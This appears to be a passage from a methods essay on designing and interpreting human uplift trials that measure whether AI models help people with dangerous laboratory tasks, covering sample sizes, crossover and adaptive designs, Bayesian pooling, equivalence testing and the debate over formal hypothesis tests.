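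Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several laboratory tasks, because each task tests a separate skill. Their finding that AI helped participants who attended regularly with cell culture (p = 0.025) would not have been significant after correcting for four tasks, which requires p below 0.0125. The finding is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial to test than as an established effect.

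Naming one main comparison in advance avoids much of this problem. If a developer's decision depends on what M adds for people who already have an open-weight model, the researchers can test that comparison at the full 5% significance level and label the others exploratory.

### Why interactions need so many people

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the sample needed to test an interaction as four times that needed to test a main effect, which here is M's effect averaged over people with and without the outside model N. The factor of four follows from the variances.

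Suppose T people are split equally among four arms, and individual results have variance σ². The main effect compares the half of the people who have M with the half who don't. The interaction adds and subtracts the averages of all four arms, each based on only a quarter of the people. The variances of the two estimates are

$$\text{Main effect: } 2\times\frac{\sigma^2}{T/2}=\frac{4\sigma^2}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{Interaction: } 4\times\frac{\sigma^2}{T/4}=\frac{16\sigma^2}{T}$$

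The estimate of an interaction has four times the variance of the estimate of a main effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many people. Detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many. With the Active Site planning rates, detecting a main effect of 21.6 points takes 144 people in total, detecting an equally large interaction takes 576, and detecting an interaction of 10.8 points takes about 2,300.

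The interactions that would worry a developer most may be the easiest to detect. In the two invented tasks from the earlier explanation of interactions, M and N were partial substitutes on task 1 (an interaction of −10 points) and strong complements on task 2 (+24 points). A one-sided test with 90% power would need about 2,450 people to detect the first interaction and 330 to detect the second. A two-sided test, which is more sensible when nobody knows whether the models help or hinder each other, needs about a fifth more people.

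A factorial trial needs far fewer participants if it only has to estimate M's average effect. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* explains that researchers usually plan such trials by averaging success rates over the other treatment, so N's effectiveness changes the number of people needed to study M. On task 1, the average success rate is 17.5% without M and 32.5% with it, and a trial with about 280 people in total across four arms could detect that 15-point difference. But once N is public, the relevant gain is the 10 points that M adds for people who already have N. Detecting this takes about 355 people in each of the two arms with N, or 710 in all.

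### Getting more from fewer people

In a **crossover design**, the same people attempt similar tasks with and without M, so differences in ability between people largely cancel out. The study needs roughly n(1 − ρ) people, where n is the number per arm in an ordinary trial and ρ is the correlation between a person's two results. Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.4 between two of their tasks. At that correlation, a crossover study would need 43 people, each doing two tasks, instead of 144 (72 per arm).

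The drawback of testing each participant both with and without M is carry-over, because people can't forget what they learned while using it. Suppose M adds 20 points, half the participants use it first, and half of its benefit carries over to their later task without it. The measured uplift is then 20 points for those who started without M and 10 for those who started with it, an average of 15. Recruiting more people would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true 20.

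Gupta and colleagues avoided this kind of carry-over by giving everyone in their crossover group the model second, but they therefore measured how much it helped people revise a plan rather than create one. A crossover therefore suits short, separate tasks better than one long project.

**Partial-progress scores** record how far each participant got, which a count of successes leaves out. Suppose M doubles the odds of getting past each stage of a task, and 6.6% of controls finish. Detecting this effect takes about 430 people per arm if only final success is scored, but about 110 if progress is scored on five levels and participants end up spread evenly across them.

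This saving depends on M helping about equally at every stage. If M only helps people get started, a trial may detect progress that never leads to more completed attacks.

**Bayesian pooling** combines evidence across tasks. The Active Site analysis estimated a separate effect for each task, but its statistical model pulled the estimates towards a common average, most strongly for tasks with little data. Even with pooling, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates on the core tasks ran from 0.69 to 2.35.

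Pooling requires extra assumptions instead of extra participants. Hong and colleagues compared four versions of their analysis and chose the one that best predicted data left out of the calculation. The versions gave similar estimates of the average effect but differed more on individual tasks. If M helps greatly with one dangerous step and not at all with the others, pooling can hide this by pulling the estimate for that step towards the others.

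**A shared control arm** reduces the number of participants needed when a trial compares several toolkits with the same alternative. Three separate two-arm trials with 98 people per arm would need 588 participants, while a four-arm trial needs 392. However, an unusually weak control group would make all three toolkits look better than they are. Researchers who add another toolkit months later also need new controls.

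**Adaptive trials** let researchers change the sample size or drop an arm as results come in, under rules set beforehand. A team that finds fewer successes than expected could recruit more people instead of finishing with too little statistical power. But repeated checks increase the chance of a false positive. If there is no real effect, someone who runs an ordinary two-sided 5% test after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of reporting one. Adaptive methods correct for this by using a stricter test at each check.

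Adapting a trial while it runs also requires recruiting participants in groups. The Active Site trial assigned all 153 participants at once, and by the time it was clear how few would finish, it was too late to add people to the same eight-week schedule. Recruiting in groups would have made it possible to add them, but more new models would have appeared during the longer trial.

**Automated screening** with AI agents can reserve human trials for the most worrying toolkits. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested also using agents as pilot participants, which could reveal a badly designed task before anyone pays people to attempt it. But agents may behave differently from people, so screening can miss a tool that helps only humans.

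Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running a human trial when the prediction crosses a set threshold. There is very little data for making such predictions. Their survey of public evaluations contains only nine uplift ratios, from studies with different tasks and control groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, suggest starting with one or more large human trials, perhaps run by a consortium. Researchers would use them to find the steps where uplift occurs, then build automated tests of those steps. That would make later screening cheaper, but someone would have to fund the large trials first.

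### Why a non-significant result does not show safety

In Vaccaro and colleagues' survey, Claude Sonnet 4 had an uplift ratio of 1.7, which was not statistically significant. A 70% improvement would matter a great deal if real, but the study was too small to tell. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that a non-significant result is consistent with both equivalence and insufficient power.

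Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, offers a way to calculate how much reassurance a test provides. If a test detects a dangerous model with probability q₁ and wrongly flags a safe one with probability q₀, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

For a trial, q₁ is the power and q₀ is the false-alarm rate. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to double the odds of success or have no effect. In a trial with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, a non-significant result multiplies the odds of a real effect by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, which reduces its probability from 50% to about 10%. With the Active Site trial's 36% power, the multiplier is 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, and the probability falls only to 40%. This calculation uses only the fact that the result wasn't significant. The success rates contain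 more information, which is a good reason to publish them with a confidence interval.

Kaur also shows that clean results become less informative as harm becomes rarer. Small trials in which nobody succeeds also provide limited information. If ten testers all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

An equivalence test lets researchers argue for safety directly. Before the trial, they choose a margin Δ, the largest difference that wouldn't matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one against an effect above +Δ and one against an effect below −Δ. With a 5% level for each test, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. For misuse, the safety claim requires only that the upper limit U is less than Δ, since a model that makes attackers less effective is no threat.

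*Safety Under Scaffolding* used such tests on AI systems and set the margin at 2 percentage points, the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. Only four of 12 comparisons between scaffolds on individual benchmarks met that margin. Across the benchmarks, one scaffold had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.017) that was also reliably smaller than 2 points, so significance alone would have made a trivial effect look important.

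Human trials can rarely recruit enough people to test such a narrow margin. If 18.8% of people succeed both with and without M, a trial needs about 260 people per arm to show with 90% power that the uplift is below 10 percentage points. A 5-point margin requires about 1,050 per arm, and a 2-point margin requires more than 6,500.

In misuse studies, researchers should base the margin on a judgement about harm, even if it is tempting to choose one that the sample can meet. If the sample is too small for that margin, they should report that the trial couldn't settle the question. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which audits AI decision systems, keeps a preregistered margin of 2 points for accuracy and notes that this is the smallest its paired comparisons can show. That may be acceptable when an error would only make software slightly worse.

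Whether the Active Site trial would have passed depends on the margin. On the core tasks, the AI arm did 1.4 points worse, with an approximate 90% interval from 8 points worse to 5 points better. If the researchers had set a margin of 10 points in advance, the trial would have met it. But the trial could not rule out a doubling of the success rate, because the 95% interval for the ratio extended to 2.62. It did rule out a ratio of 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect that would matter for safety. The researchers set none of these margins beforehand, so they can't claim that the trial passed.

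A margin in percentage points is also easy to meet on a very hard task. When 6.6% of controls succeed, an uplift just under 10 points would more than double the success rate. On an impossible task, both arms would score zero and the model would pass, although it might help greatly with an easier route to the same harm. Researchers therefore need some evidence that the task leaves room for uplift, such as a demonstration that a group of experts can complete it.

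### The dispute over formal testing

After their ten-person pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense for uplift studies to seek statistical power or test formal hypotheses, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record the number and type of mistakes at each stage and describe closely how people use the AI. They also say that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies.

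Close observation can reveal things that comparing success rates would miss. In the Los Alamos trial, for example, the instructions to press a nonexistent red button suggested that the models' advice about equipment was a weak point and a possible place for safeguards. With five people per arm, that observation was probably more useful than any p-value.

The argument that people vary too much for formal testing is weaker. Researchers use random assignment and large samples because people vary, and that variation affects a detailed description of a few participants just as much. Some developers also need to make a decision based on the results. Amazon used its study by Gupta and colleagues to decide which safeguards to add before release, and a detailed account without a threshold would have left more room to explain away an unwelcome result.

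Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are better. As a rule of thumb, they suggest at least 100 people in the treatment group if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, so that the study can detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such case. A study would need about 300 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

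The 2026 guidelines, by contrast, recommend p below 0.005 for novel causal claims about AI, because early studies set precedents and researchers have many choices that can produce false positives. They allow a less strict threshold for direct replications or preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. When there is no good estimate of the effect size, they advise planning for 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At the 0.005 threshold, a two-sided test with 90% power then needs roughly 210 to 370 people per group.

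For the Active Site planning rates, the 0.005 level would require about 141 people per arm. Applying it to a trial with 72 per arm would cut the power from 90% to about 55%, so the trial would miss the expected effect nearly half the time. The guidelines reduce this problem by treating p-values as a scale of evidence, with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong", instead of a pass mark, so p = 0.02 should still concern a developer. But a developer with a commercial reason to release the model might treat anything above 0.005 as reassurance.

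Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% significance level but ask for 95% power, because missing a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than delaying a safe one. At the Active Site rates, a one-sided test would then need about 91 people per arm. These settings suit a release decision better than the 0.5% level, which makes the most sense for claims to have discovered an effect. When a developer claims that a model is safe, the error to guard against is a false claim of no uplift, so a strict level would be more useful in the equivalence test. Using 0.5% instead of 5% there would raise the sample for a 10-point margin from about 260 to 450 people per arm.

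Few biology trials will reach such numbers soon. McCaslin and colleagues accept that long, expensive studies may have to be small, but think these can still be informative if researchers don't overstate the results. Researchers can report a small study's success rates, an interval for the uplift, the observers' notes, and how large an uplift the study would probably have missed.
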